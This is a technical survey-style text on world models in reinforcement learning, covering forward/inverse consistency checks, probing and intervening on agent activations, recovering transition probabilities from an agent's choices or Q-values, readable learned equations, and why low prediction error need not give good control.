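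A failed check doesn't show which model is wrong. The forward model may have predicted the wrong outcome, or the inverse model may have inferred the wrong action from a correct prediction. The check can also fail when both models are right. At the real wall in cell 5, the forward model correctly predicts that "right" will leave the robot where it is, and an inverse model trained on the second operator's data correctly favours "stay". A person can catch this case by running the forward model on the inferred action. It predicts cell 5 for "stay" as well, so the two actions have the same result. Ye and colleagues avoided some of these cases by leaving out static scenes.

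The check can also help a robot choose between plans. A world-action model proposes an action and generates a video of the expected result, but the two may not match. In *Seeing Through the Illusion*, Ahmed, Mostajabdaveh and colleagues (2026) had such a model produce four proposals at each decision. An inverse model inferred the robot's movement from each video, and the program compared that movement with the proposed action. In a simulated test, choosing the best match raised the success rate from 6% to 16%. Choosing by predicted progress on the task gave 20%, and combining both scores with a check that the action was physically reasonable gave 24%. Each figure comes from 50 attempts, so the differences between the selection methods could be due to chance.

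### Why two models can agree and both be wrong

Ahmed and colleagues point out that an action can match its imagined result even if that result won't happen. For example, when the robot is in cell 2 facing the yellow line, the forward model predicts that the action "right" will leave it in cell 2 with the line still ahead. Given that prediction, the inverse model assigns "right" a probability of 0.857. The two outputs are consistent, but the robot would actually move to cell 3. Both models make the same mistake because they learned from days when the line meant a barrier. More training on the same data would only make them more certain.

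The models can also agree because their shared code leaves something out. In the nine-cell ring, a code that merged every third cell passed the check for every action.

Training the models to agree creates another risk. *Markovian Dynamics Enforcer* (2026) trains a forward and an inverse model on sequences of states without recorded actions, with each providing a training signal for the other. The paper warns that if the only test is whether the inferred action reproduces the next state, the pair can settle on a "mutually convenient" solution with no clear physical meaning. For example, both models might swap "left" and "right" throughout, just as latent-action models can swap their codes. The inferred actions would still reproduce the next states, but a robot that used these labels would go the wrong way. The method therefore freezes parts of the system during training to limit how far the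 two models can adjust to each other.

In a related check on physical simulations, Scheinker (2026), in *Round-Trip Consistency*, trained one model to predict both forwards and backwards in time, without any actions. The model predicts several steps forward, then the same number back, and Scheinker measures how far the result is from the starting state. A backward model that always returned to the same starting state would pass whatever the forward model had predicted, so agreement counts as evidence only if different final states lead back to different starting states.

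Suppose each backward step keeps at least a fraction μ of the distance between any two states. Let c be the measured gap at the start, and let δ be the gap the backward model would leave if it began from the true final state. The forward error after n steps is then at most

(c + δ) / μⁿ

If μ is 0.8, c is 0.01 and δ is 0.02, the error after ten steps could be as large as 0.28, or 28 times the measured gap. The guarantee therefore weakens quickly as rollouts get longer.

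The check worked better in simulations of magnetised gas than this worst case suggests. Scheinker compared rollouts of equal length and found that those with larger gaps nearly always had larger true errors (rank correlations of 0.91 to 0.98). Gap size and true error were less strongly correlated across points along the same rollout (0.69).

### Adding evidence the models did not share

One way to find a mistake the models share is to use data that at least one of them has not learned from. *World Action Verifier* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses video without recorded actions, which usually covers many more situations than a robot's own data. By the identity that links the forward and inverse models, a predicted next state should be plausible even without considering the action, and the given action should be able to produce it. Video can help to test the first condition, and an inverse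 model can test the second.

They also change the order of the round trip, starting with a model trained on video that proposes a plausible future state. The inverse model infers an action that would reach that state, and the forward model predicts the result of the action. The program compares this prediction with the proposed state. If the forward model went first and made a bad prediction, the inverse model would receive a state unlike any in its training data and might fail too.

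In the corridor, a video might show other robots crossing the yellow line. The video model could then propose cell 3 as the next state, and the inverse model could infer "right". The forward model would predict that the robot stays in cell 2, and the disagreement would expose the video model's mistake. This works only if the inverse model can handle a transition it has never seen. Liu and colleagues make this more likely by training it to use only a small part of the state. An inverse model that looked at the robot's position and ignored the line would still infer "right".

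Their experiments in a simple grid world support this design. They trained both models in scenes with 6 objects and tested them in scenes with up to 14. The forward model's accuracy fell quickly as the number of objects grew, while the inverse model's stayed stable. The forward model also did worse when floor tiles changed colour at random, which hardly affected the inverse model. Across nine tasks, including simulated robot manipulation, the full system needed about half as much data as other methods of choosing what to try next.

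The system carries out the action with the largest disagreement and adds the real result to the training data, rather than treating the disagreement as proof that the forward model is wrong. For the corridor robot, a single step to the right would show that the barrier has gone.

*Is the Future Compatible?* (Ruan, Hsiao and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely the futures predicted by two world-action models matched what happened when simulated robots carried out the actions. Successful attempts generally had closer matches. A randomly chosen successful attempt had a closer match than a randomly chosen failed one 77% of the time for one model and 88% for the other, but these figures cover only the tasks on which successful attempts had closer matches on average. Comparing predictions with real results can also be misleading if the agent does very little.

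On some other tasks, such as turning on a tap, the failed attempts matched the predictions better, because the robot had often stalled and a nearly motionless scene is easy to predict. The corridor robot has the same problem. As long as it stays in cell 2, all its predictions about its own actions are correct, but it never learns that it could reach the charger.

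## Reading a world model from an agent's internals or behaviour

Researchers can query forward, inverse and reverse models directly, but many agents have none of them as separate components. Even when an agent has a forward model, its policy may have learned something different. "An agent's world model" can therefore mean the explicit forward model, the knowledge encoded in the policy's activations (the numbers its network computes as it runs), or the dynamics implied by the agent's choices.

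All three can differ in the corridor robot that stays in cell 2 because of a yellow line. Suppose engineers retrain its forward model after the barrier is removed but keep the old policy. The forward model now predicts that "right" leads to cell 3. The policy's activations still contain information about the line, because the camera shows it, and the robot's choices are still consistent with something blocking cell 3. A person who reads only the forward model would wrongly conclude that the robot acts as if the way is clear.

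### Probes and interventions

A probe tests whether a network's activations contain a particular quantity, such as the position of a ball. The researcher runs the network on many situations and records its activations along with the true positions. The researcher then freezes the network, trains a small model (the probe) to predict the position from the activations, and tests it on situations it has not seen. The usual score is R², the share of the variation in position that the probe explains. A perfect probe scores 1, one that always guesses the average scores 0, and one that does worse than guessing the average scores below 0.

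A high probe score alone doesn't show that the network has learned anything, because the position may be just as easy to read from the original image. Researchers therefore train the same kind of probe on the raw input and on the activations of an untrained network for comparison. They also train a probe on shuffled values, which no longer match the activations. If that probe still scores well on new situations, the test is probably flawed.

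A probe's success is also harder to interpret when the probe is complex. A linear probe only computes a weighted sum of the activations, but a large nonlinear probe might compute the position itself, even if the agent doesn't.

Even a probe that passes these tests shows only that the information is present. Suppose the corridor robot's policy outputs "right" whatever the camera shows. Its early layers still process the picture, so a probe could recover the cell number from them even though the number has no effect on the robot's actions.

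The probe's weights define a direction along which the activations change as the quantity changes. To test whether the network uses this information, a researcher can shift the activations in that direction, run the rest of the network, and check whether the output changes as it should. The researcher compares the result with a shift of the same size in a random direction, since almost any large disturbance will change the output somehow.

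### Locating the ball in Breakout and Pong

Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, probed two world models, IRIS and DIAMOND, trained on the Atari games Breakout and Pong. IRIS, introduced in *Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models* (2022), converts each image into 16 tokens from a vocabulary of 512, and a transformer predicts the tokens that follow. DIAMOND generates the next image with a diffusion model. Zhang recorded activations for 10,000 frames of each game and took the true positions from the game's memory. The table gives the best R² for Breakout.

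| Quantity | IRIS, linear | IRIS, nonlinear | DIAMOND, linear | DIAMOND, nonlinear | Raw pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, horizontal | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.91 | −1.31 |
| Ball, vertical | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.63 | −0.48 |
| Paddle position | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Score | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

For the ball, probes on raw pixels, an untrained model and shuffled labels all scored below 0, so training had made its position much easier to read. The paddle and the score were just as easy to read from the raw pixels, so the near-perfect results for them are weak evidence of what the models learned. In Pong, linear probes recovered the ball's position even better, scoring 0.97 for IRIS and 0.98 for DIAMOND, probably because the scene is simpler.

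Zhang concludes that both models represent the game approximately linearly, because nonlinear probes did only slightly better than linear ones. But the gap depends on the layer. In one of DIAMOND's later layers, a nonlinear probe scored 0.91 for the ball's horizontal position in Breakout, while a linear probe scored −0.27. A researcher who used only linear probes would have concluded that this layer didn't encode the position.

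These results concern only the positions of objects, and none of the probes tested for the ball's velocity. IRIS's image encoder alone gave a score of 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position, and the transformer, which makes the predictions, added only 0.02. Zhang acknowledges that probes trained on single frames may miss what the transformer encodes about time.

Zhang also intervened on a middle layer of IRIS during Breakout. The further Zhang moved the activations along a probe's direction, the more the predicted tokens changed, with correlations of at least 0.96. Shifts along the paddle's direction changed the predictions about 16 times as much as shifts along the ball's. Zhang takes this as evidence that the model uses these representations, but reports no comparison with random directions. Zhang also measured only how much the predictions changed, not whether a shift towards "ball further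 left" moved the predicted ball left.

### Plans in an agent with no world model

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) describes a stronger test on an agent that plays Sokoban. In this puzzle, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8 × 8 grid, and one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. The agent is model-free, meaning it has no explicit model of its environment. Its network has three layers, each storing 32 numbers for every square and updating them three times before each move.

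The researchers guessed that an agent that plans would represent, for each square, the direction from which it will next step onto the square and the direction in which it will next push a box off it, with "never" as a possible value for either. A linear probe predicted each of these from the 32 numbers for that square alone, and did far better than a probe on the observed board. Adding the numbers for the eight neighbouring squares made little difference, so the network seems to store this information square by square.

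The probes' predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually form connected paths from boxes to targets. Some paths grew forwards from a box and others backwards from a target. When a short route was blocked, the agent sometimes replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the probes predicted its later moves more accurately, as one would expect if the agent used the extra time to improve its plan.

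To test whether the plan affected behaviour, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares on the short route, and a direction pointing along the long route to one square at its start. When they did this in the third layer, the agent solved the level by the long route in 98.8% of attempts, compared with 27.8% for random vectors of similar size. In levels where the agent had to push a box along the long route, the rates were 80.6% and 4.1%. The effect on boxes was weaker in the first layer, where the rates were 56.2% and 31.5%.

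This is better evidence of use than the IRIS result because the researchers specified in advance what the agent should do, and the agent did it. The comparison with random vectors matters because they sometimes sent the agent the long way too.

The probes' labels came from what the agent later did, so they show the results it expects from the moves it intends to make, not a full forward model. They can't show what the agent would expect from a push it never considers. The researchers also had to guess which facts to look for, and they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

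### How choices reveal transition probabilities

An agent's behaviour can reveal its world model even when its activations are unavailable. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent is good enough at a wide enough range of goals, the environment's transition probabilities can be estimated from its policy to within a known error.

The agent in the proof receives a goal and the history so far, and outputs an action. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as "reach cell 4, then step right and land in cell 5", or an either-or choice between sequences. Its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. The competence assumption is that for every goal of depth n or less, the agent's probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the highest possible. For example, if the best policy would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.1,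 the agent must succeed at least 72% of the time. The environment must have a finite number of states, fixed transition probabilities, at least two actions and a route from every state to every other. The agent must see the full state, and its policy must be deterministic.

Suppose a person wants to know how often the careful step on the slippery floor takes the robot from cell 4 to cell 5. The true probability is 0.9. The robot starts in cell 1, and the person gives it a choice between two sequences:

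- Begin with "stay", then take the careful step from cell 4 ten times and reach cell 5 at most k times.
- Begin with "left", then take the careful step from cell 4 ten times and reach cell 5 more than k times.

The robot can always return to cell 4 between attempts and has no time limit, so only the number of successes is uncertain. Its first action therefore depends on how many successes it predicts.

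| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k | Better first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.07 | 0.93 | left |
| 8 | 0.26 | 0.74 | left |
| 9 | 0.65 | 0.35 | stay |

The algorithm raises k until the robot's first action switches, here at k = 9. It then subtracts 0.5 from k and divides by the number of attempts, which gives 8.5 / 10 = 0.85. The ten attempts don't have to be carried out, because the algorithm only checks the policy's first action. Repeating this for every state, action and next state gives a complete forward model.

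A less competent robot may switch later. With δ = 0.5, it may choose the worse bet as long as that bet's chance of winning is at least half that of the better bet. At k = 9 it could still begin with "left", since 0.35 is more than half of 0.65. The switch would then come at k = 10, giving an estimate of 0.95.

Richens and colleagues proved that the error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

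where P is the true transition probability. Testing the step 100 times requires a goal depth of 201. With P = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the error is then at most √(0.18 / 180) = 0.032. With 400 attempts the limit falls to 0.016. Even if δ is 0.9, so that the agent may succeed only a tenth as often as the best policy, the error after 100 attempts is at most 0.095.

The bound is less useful for rare events. If an action causes an accident once in a thousand attempts, the same formula with 100 attempts and δ = 0.1 allows an error of 0.0033, more than three times the accident's probability. The agent could meet the competence assumption even if its world model gave the accident zero probability.

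### Why immediate goals reveal nothing

Richens and colleagues also proved that this approach cannot work for an agent that pursues only immediate goals, which it must achieve with its next action. Suppose rain starts with the same probability whatever the agent does. If the goal is for it to rain at the next step, every action is equally good whether that probability is 0.01 or 0.99, so no procedure can estimate it, even roughly, from a perfect agent's policy.

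A deeper either-or goal can reveal the probability that rain will start, because the agent has to bet on whether it will start more than k times in ten. An inverse model would not contain this probability.

### Testing the algorithm

The researchers tested a simplified version of the algorithm in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents learned from 500 to 10,000 steps of random experience. At a goal depth of 600, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.155 for the agents with the least experience and 0.031 for those with the most. The algorithm worked well on average even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the competence assumption.

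For the most experienced agents, raising the goal depth from 100 to 600 lowered the error only from 0.032 to 0.031. The remaining error probably came from the agents' limited experience, which deeper goals can't correct. All the agents planned with an explicit learned model, which the algorithm had no access to. The experiment therefore shows that the algorithm can recover a model known to exist, but not that a model-free agent has one.

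### True dynamics or the agent's own model?

Richens and colleagues say they aim to recover the environment's true dynamics up to an error bound, rather than the subjective model the agent uses to choose actions. The difference matters most when the agent is wrong. Suppose a person asks the robot in front of the yellow line to bet on how often "right" will take it from cell 2 to cell 3. If the robot acts as though the barrier were still there, it will always bet on the lowest number of successes. With ten attempts, the algorithm then estimates the probability of success as 0.05, although the true probability is 1.

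This does not contradict the theorem, which assumes a competent agent, because the robot fails at the goal. The estimate may still describe the robot's own model, since Richens and colleagues show that the algorithm recovers an agent's subjective model if the agent's choices are nearly optimal according to that model. But that result assumes that the agent has such a model and acts on it consistently, which is often what an inspector wants to find out.

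*Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that the theorem doesn't show whether or how the agent represents the model internally. It also notes that behaviour alone cannot reveal both an agent's goal and its model. If the robot stays in cell 2, it may have learned that the way to the charger is blocked, or reaching the charger may not be its goal. The algorithm avoids this ambiguity by giving the agent a goal, so it works only on agents that accept goals.

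Competence at every goal is also a demanding requirement. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved that a suboptimal policy that depends only on the current state and goal will fall below any chosen level of relative success on some sufficiently deep goal. They therefore certify one transition at a time. In a 625-cell maze, an agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door when these were placed at certified transitions, but often went in loops when its targets were at uncertified ones. Certification requires the true transition probability, from a simulator or from measurements, so it can confirm that an agent has learned something the inspector already knows, but it can't be used to learn about an unfamiliar environment.

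Others have relaxed the original assumptions. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) requires good performance only on average over a set of test goals. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to stochastic policies and agents that see only part of the state, provided δ is below 0.5. Oddly, as Cifuentes acknowledges, the theorem holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the true states and the agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. If the goals refer only to what the agent can observe, it may do perfectly well without knowing the underlying dynamics.

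Exact transition probabilities can't answer every question about what would have happened. Suppose a careful step succeeds with probability 0.9 and a hurried step with probability 0.2. If a careful step has just failed, these probabilities don't determine whether a hurried one would have worked on that occasion. *What Capable Agents Must Know* explains that answering this requires a further model of how chance jointly affects the outcomes of different actions.

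### Recovering a model from Q-values

Many model-free agents learn Q-values, which estimate the total reward from taking an action and then following the policy. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) showed how to extract a forward model from the Q-values of an agent trained on several goals.

Q-values for one goal may not be enough to show where an action leads. If the robot's goal is cell 3, an action that leads to cell 2 has the same Q-value as one that leads to cell 4, because both cells are one step from the goal. If the robot has also learned Q-values for reaching cell 5, these distinguish the two actions, because cell 4 is closer to cell 5 than cell 2 is.

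When outcomes are random, each goal provides one equation for the unknown probabilities:

Q(s,a) = Σ p(s'|s,a) × (r(s') + γV(s'))

Here r is the reward for arriving in s', γ is the discount and V is the value of s' under the policy. The method, called P-learning, starts with a guess for the probabilities and adjusts it until the equations for all the goals hold as closely as possible. If there are too few goals, many models fit and the result depends partly on the initial guess. Errors in the Q-values also carry over into the model.

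Letcher and colleagues recovered the dynamics of a grid maze called FourRooms almost perfectly with 1 goal when moves were deterministic, 4 when wind could push the agent, and 20 when it could teleport at random. They also extracted a model from an agent that had learned to move a two-joint arm to four positions. A policy trained only inside this model was nearly optimal at reaching target joint speeds, which the original agent had never practised. The agent's Q-values therefore contained information about the arm's dynamics that its training goals did not directly require.

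### Building a model that people can read

A designer can also build a forward model to be readable from the start. In *world2vec*, Schmidt, Gonzalez Laiz and colleagues (2026) train an encoder and a forward model from images and actions, without rewards. The encoder receives three consecutive images to capture velocity. The forward model predicts the latent state's rate of change, from which the program calculates the next latent state. For control tasks, training compares rollouts of 10 to 40 steps with the encoder's codes for the later images, and an extra loss term prevents collapse.

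In the readable version, each rate of change is a weighted sum of simple terms, such as z₁, z₂ and z₁z₂. A penalty pushes most of the weights towards zero, leaving short equations. For a weight bouncing on a spring, the result might be

rate of change of z₁ = z₂

rate of change of z₂ = −4z₁ − 0.5z₂

If z₁ is the position and z₂ the velocity, then −4 describes the pull of the spring and −0.5 describes the friction. A person can read both from the equations without running the model.

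But the latent state may mix position and velocity, which would give the same spring different equations. Schmidt and colleagues translated their equations into familiar quantities by comparing latent states with the true states, which an inspector may not have. The readable version performed about as well as a neural network on 71 simulated chaotic systems without actions. They print the recovered equations for only one system, so readers see the method's results only under good conditions: they chose that system from the ten with the best predictions because its equations varied least between training runs.

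This structure assumes that the environment changes smoothly, that a few images determine its state, and that a short sum of the chosen terms can describe its dynamics. A ball hitting a wall breaks the first assumption because its velocity reverses almost instantly. Simple polynomial terms would fit the bounce badly, even if they described the rest of the flight exactly.

For control, the researchers used a neural network instead of readable equations. They compared it with DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, which learned from rewards while acting in each task, whereas World2vec learned from recordings of random actions. The prediction score is the R² for latent states one second ahead, averaged over the three tasks. The highest possible reward is 1,000.

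| | DreamerV3 | TD-MPC2 | world2vec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction score | 0.52 | 0.16 | 0.98 |
| Reward, Pendulum | 668 | 911 | 826 |
| Reward, Reacher | 792 | 744 | 895 |
| Reward, CartPole | 899 | 894 | 232 |

TD-MPC2 earned high rewards although its predictions a second ahead were poor, so an inspector would learn little from its rollouts about the environment over that time. World2vec predicted its own latent states accurately but failed at CartPole, which requires balancing a pole on a moving cart. In a stricter test, the program was given the prediction for one second ahead in CartPole and had to pick out the correct future from among 512 wrong ones. It succeeded only 39% of the time, which helps to explain the failure.

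### Choosing a method

Which method a person can use depends first on what they can access.

| Method | Access needed | What it recovers | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading an explicit forward model | the model, and a decoder if it is latent | predicted next states | the policy may not use the model |
| Probe | activations and true values | whether a quantity is present | the network may not use it, or the probe may compute it |
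| Intervention | the ability to change activations | whether information affects the output | any large disturbance may have an effect |
| Choices between goals | the ability to set goals and query the policy | transition probabilities | the estimates may be wrong where the agent is not competent |
| Q-values | Q-values, policy and rewards for several goals | a model that fits the Q-values | many models may fit |
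| Readable equations | control over the model's design and training | rules for the latent state | the environment may not fit the form of the equations |

Combining several methods would help engineers locate the fault in the retrained corridor robot. Its forward model correctly predicts that "right" leads to cell 3, but its bets imply that the way is blocked, so the engineers need to change the policy. They could use a probe to find the direction in the policy's activations that represents the yellow line, then shift the activations to remove that representation. If the robot moves to cell 3 after this shift but not after random shifts of the same size, the line was keeping it in cell 2.

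## Why low prediction error does not guarantee good control

The usual score for a forward model is its average error over recorded transitions. Good control may depend on only a few of those transitions, or on a few details in each, so a model with lower average error can produce a worse plan. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) named this problem "objective mismatch", because the model is trained to predict accurately but the designer wants the agent to earn more reward.

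### A better model with a worse plan

Suppose the corridor has chargers in cells 1 and 5, and a locked door between cells 4 and 5. The robot starts in cell 4. The state consists of the cell number and the air temperature, which does not affect movement. In 10 of 1,000 test transitions, the robot tries to go through the door.

Model A's only error is predicting that the robot will reach cell 5 in those ten transitions, so its mean squared error is 10 × 1² / 1,000 = 0.01. Model B predicts every move correctly but is wrong by 0.2 degrees about every temperature, so its mean squared error is 0.2² = 0.04. Model A has a quarter of the error, but a planner that uses it sends the robot into the locked door. Re-planning doesn't help, because each new search uses the same wrong prediction. With model B, the robot moves left three times and reaches the charger.

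Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, gives a condition under which a low error in the predicted state is enough. Let V be the value the model assigns to each state under a policy. The condition is that, for any two states,

|V(s₁) − V(s₂)| ≤ L × ‖s₁ − s₂‖

for some modest constant L. A small error in the predicted state then causes at most L times that error in its value. Standard linear control problems satisfy this condition. The corridor doesn't, because cells 4 and 5 are neighbours but only one has a charger. Nor do many tasks that involve contact.

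Lambert and colleagues measured the mismatch on two simulated tasks, using 1,000 models for balancing a pole on a cart and 2,400 for a running robot called the half-cheetah. For each model, they compared the likelihood it assigned to test transitions with the reward a planner earned by using it. Higher likelihood tended to go with higher reward on expert transitions, but they found no clear trend on transitions from across the whole state space.

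They also searched for small changes to a pole-balancing model that would lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. They changed only the last layer, about 1% of the parameters. The reward fell from 176 to 98, while the likelihood rose slightly. Ordinary training doesn't search for such changes, so the result shows only that a bad model can have nearly the same parameters as a good one and a likelihood at least as high.

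Lambert and colleagues partly remedied this by giving transitions more weight in training the closer they were to the best trajectory. This helped when data were scarce, but it requires knowing the best trajectory in advance. Models trained too narrowly around that trajectory also did worse, because they failed when the robot strayed from it. In *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023) surveyed the many remedies proposed since then and still considered it an open question how best to learn a model.

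### How a planner finds the model's mistakes

A planner can stumble on the kind of harmful model errors that Lambert and colleagues searched for deliberately, because it picks the action sequence with the highest predicted reward. That sequence may be the best one, or it may be the one whose reward the model overestimates most.

Suppose 100 plans would each earn a reward of 5, and the model's estimates contain independent random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The estimates are right on average, but the highest will typically be about 7.5. With 10,000 plans, it will be about 8.9. A longer search therefore makes the chosen plan's predicted reward less accurate without improving its real reward. If some plans are much worse than the others, the planner may choose one of them.

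A robot that wrongly expects a door to be open will soon bump into it, and can learn from this if it keeps collecting data. But if it wrongly expects a barrier, like the one in front of the yellow line, it may never go there and collect the data that would correct the error.

Video models of robots often overestimate how well a policy will perform. In *WorldArena*, Shang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained five policies of differing skill and ran each one inside two world models. Success rates were consistently higher in both models than in the physics simulator. Shang and colleagues suggest the models had partly overfitted to successful examples.

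*WorldSimProbe* (Co, Hu et al., 2026) found more specific errors in six video models. In one cube-stacking task with increasingly disturbed commands, the simulated robot began to fail at a disturbance of 0.05, but LingBot-VA predicted success until 0.374 and Cosmos-3-Nano until 1.78. Other tests used scenes in which the robot looked about to touch an object, although its commands could not produce contact. The object should have stayed still, but the models passed only 38.6% of these tests on average. A planner using such a model could choose actions that never grip the object and still predict that the robot will lift it.

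*Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky et al., 2021) proposes training the model and the policy towards a single objective. A classifier learns to distinguish real transitions from predicted ones. The model learns to produce transitions that the classifier classifies as real, and the policy learns to avoid states where the predictions look unrealistic. This discourages the policy from exploiting the model's errors, provided the classifier can detect them.

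### Keeping only what affects value

Another response is to stop asking the model to predict everything. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a model needs to be right only about what the planner will use. They fix a set of policies and a set of functions v that assign a value to each state. A model is value equivalent to the environment if, for every policy and function in these sets, it gives the correct result in every state for

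expected value of [ r + γ v(s') ]

This quantity is called a Bellman update, and planners that work with values compute it repeatedly.

A model that leaves out the temperature is value equivalent as long as v depends only on the cell number. A value-equivalent model can even predict the wrong cell. As with Q-values for a single goal, a value function for a charger in cell 3 has the same value at cells 2 and 4, so a model that predicts one instead of the other can still be value equivalent. Adding a second value function, for a charger in cell 5, rules that model out because its values at the two cells differ.

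Grimm and colleagues proved that adding policies and functions shrinks the set of acceptable models until only the true one remains. In the five-cell corridor, a transition model has 60 free numbers, four for each of the 15 combinations of cell and action. Three policies (always left, always stay and always right) and five independent functions are enough to determine all 60. With fewer functions, a simpler model may do equally well.

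*Reinforcement Learning* notes that a learned model is nearly always too simple to represent its environment fully. Grimm and colleagues proved that training such a model to maximize likelihood can miss a value-equivalent model, even when it has the capacity to represent one. In the corridor, a small network might learn to predict the temperature instead of the door.

The best-known agent of this kind is MuZero, which plays Go, chess, shogi and Atari games. *UniZero* (2024) describes MuZero's three networks: an encoder that turns past observations into a latent state, a dynamics network that predicts the next latent state and the reward for an action, and a third network that outputs action probabilities and a value. A tree search then uses these predictions to choose an action. MuZero is trained to predict rewards, values and action probabilities, but nothing requires a predicted latent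 state to match what the agent later observes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the result as a model that is correct about value even when it is wrong about the full observations.

### Two counterexamples to the MuZero loss

Jiang examines a simplified version of MuZero's loss that covers only rewards. In training, the model starts from a recorded state and is given the recorded actions. The loss compares the predicted rewards with the recorded ones but does not measure errors in the predicted states.

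In the first counterexample, a two-step game, the first move leads to room A or room C with equal probability. In room A, going left earns 1 and going right earns nothing. In room C, the rewards are reversed. A player who looks at the room before choosing can always earn 1. A wrong model predicts that the first move always leads to a third room, B, where either direction earns 0.5.

Suppose the recorded players chose at random. The true model samples a room, which differs from the recorded room half the time. When it differs, the reward prediction is wrong by 1, so the average squared error is 1/2. The wrong model always predicts 0.5 and is off by 0.5, so its average squared error is 1/4. Training therefore selects the wrong model, which assigns the best policy a value of 0.5 instead of 1. If the program averaged over many sampled rooms before comparing rewards, the two models would have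 the same error, so the loss still would not favor the true one.

The second counterexample has no randomness. A player chooses left or right at each of H steps, and only the last choice matters: left earns 1 and right earns nothing. The wrong model tracks all the choices and predicts the same rewards as the true model, except for a reward of 100 for going right every time. If players choose at random and H is 20, about one game in a million contains that sequence. Ten thousand recorded games would almost certainly not include it, even though every individual choice appears in the data thousands of times.

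A planner that uses the wrong model will go right every time, because the model predicts that this earns 100, and it will earn nothing. In this game, a loss on the next state would expose the mistake, because the true game has only one state per step and the wrong model has a different state for every history. But a latent model can store the history in its latent code, which the reward loss doesn't measure.

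These games are artificial, and Jiang points out that the loss may be justified in more structured settings, such as some linear systems. An agent that plays new games would also discover the false reward as soon as it tried to collect it, but an agent that learns only from a fixed dataset cannot try.

### What an inspector loses

A person can't judge a value-equivalent model only by comparing its predictions with what happens in the environment. If the model predicts that the robot will arrive in cell 4 and it arrives in cell 2, the model may still be adequate for reaching a charger in cell 3. The same prediction would be a serious error if the robot later needed to reach cell 5.

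MuZero's latent states are also hard to view. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) trains MuZero together with a decoder that turns these states into images. For Atari games, it adds a loss that keeps predicted latent states consistent with the encoder's codes for the actual observations. These additions change the model, so the images don't show what an ordinary MuZero would have learned. Without a consistency loss, according to *UniZero*, the predicted states can drift away from the encoder's codes, which makes planning unstable.

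The values can be unreliable too. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, 2023) found that MuZero's model evaluates unseen policies poorly. This harms MuZero's play less than one might expect, because the agent's policy steers the search towards actions for which the model is more accurate. An inspector doesn't have that protection when asking what would have happened if the agent had done something it would never normally do, which is where the model is least reliable.

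### Swapping recorded futures for generated ones

Objective mismatch also occurs in systems that generate a video and use an inverse model to turn it into commands. The video model's training loss covers the whole image, but the commands depend mostly on the gripper and the object it is handling. When the robot fails, the error could come from either model.

Zhao and colleagues separated the two by freezing an inverse model and changing only the source of the future images. Given two images, their inverse model, AoE ("Align Once, Evaluate Everywhere"), predicts where the gripper starts and ends in the picture, how its depth and orientation change, and whether it opens or closes. A program then uses the camera's known position to convert these predictions into a movement in space. AoE was trained on 9,637 hours of robot data, but neither it nor the video models had trained on the LIBERO test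 tasks.

The success rate was 72.3% for replayed actions, 57.0% with recorded video, and at most 0.4% with generated video. Generating 50 videos for each starting point and counting a success if any of them succeeded raised the rate to only 5.9% for Cosmos and 4.6% for WAN2.2.

Three people rated each video, 200 per source, without knowing which model had made it. They judged that 77% of the Cosmos videos were plausible and 67.5% showed the task completed, but only 0.5% of the same videos led to success.

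The researchers then edited short clips to find out which errors mattered. In recorded clips, shifting the area where the gripper met the object by four pixels lowered success from 75.5% to 23.0%, although people still found 86% of the edited clips plausible. An edit of the same size to the background left success at 72.5%. The researchers also repaired generated clips by pasting in parts of the real images. Repairing the background raised success from 1.5% to 3.0%, while repairing the area of contact raised it to 32.0%. As in the locked door example, a small part of the prediction determines the outcome but has little effect on the average error.

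Common measures of image similarity were poor at distinguishing successful predictions from failed ones. SSIM, for example, ranked a successful prediction above a failed one only 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Comparing the actions that AoE recovered from the generated and real images raised this to 79%.

### Training on the recovered action

Zhao and colleagues turned that comparison into a training loss, which they call VITA. In simplified form, it is

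‖f(generated) − f(recorded)‖² + ‖f(generated) − true action‖²

where f is the frozen inverse model's output for the current image and a given future image. The video model trains on this together with its usual loss. AoE's parameters stay fixed, but the error passes back through it to the generated pixels.

For a small image error Δ, the first term is approximately ‖JΔ‖², where J describes how much each pixel affects AoE's output. If a pixel on the gripper affects the output 100 times as much as a pixel on the wall, the same error on the gripper adds 10,000 times as much to this term. The loss therefore reweights errors by their effect on the action. Lambert and colleagues had tried to reweight errors by distance from the best trajectory, but computing this loss doesn't require knowing that trajectory.

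With the new loss, success on the unseen LIBERO tasks rose to 47.0% for WAN2.2 and 51.7% for Cosmos, not far below the 57.0% for recorded video. On the hard version of RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots, success rose from about 1% to 40.4% for WAN2.2 and 36.4% for Cosmos.

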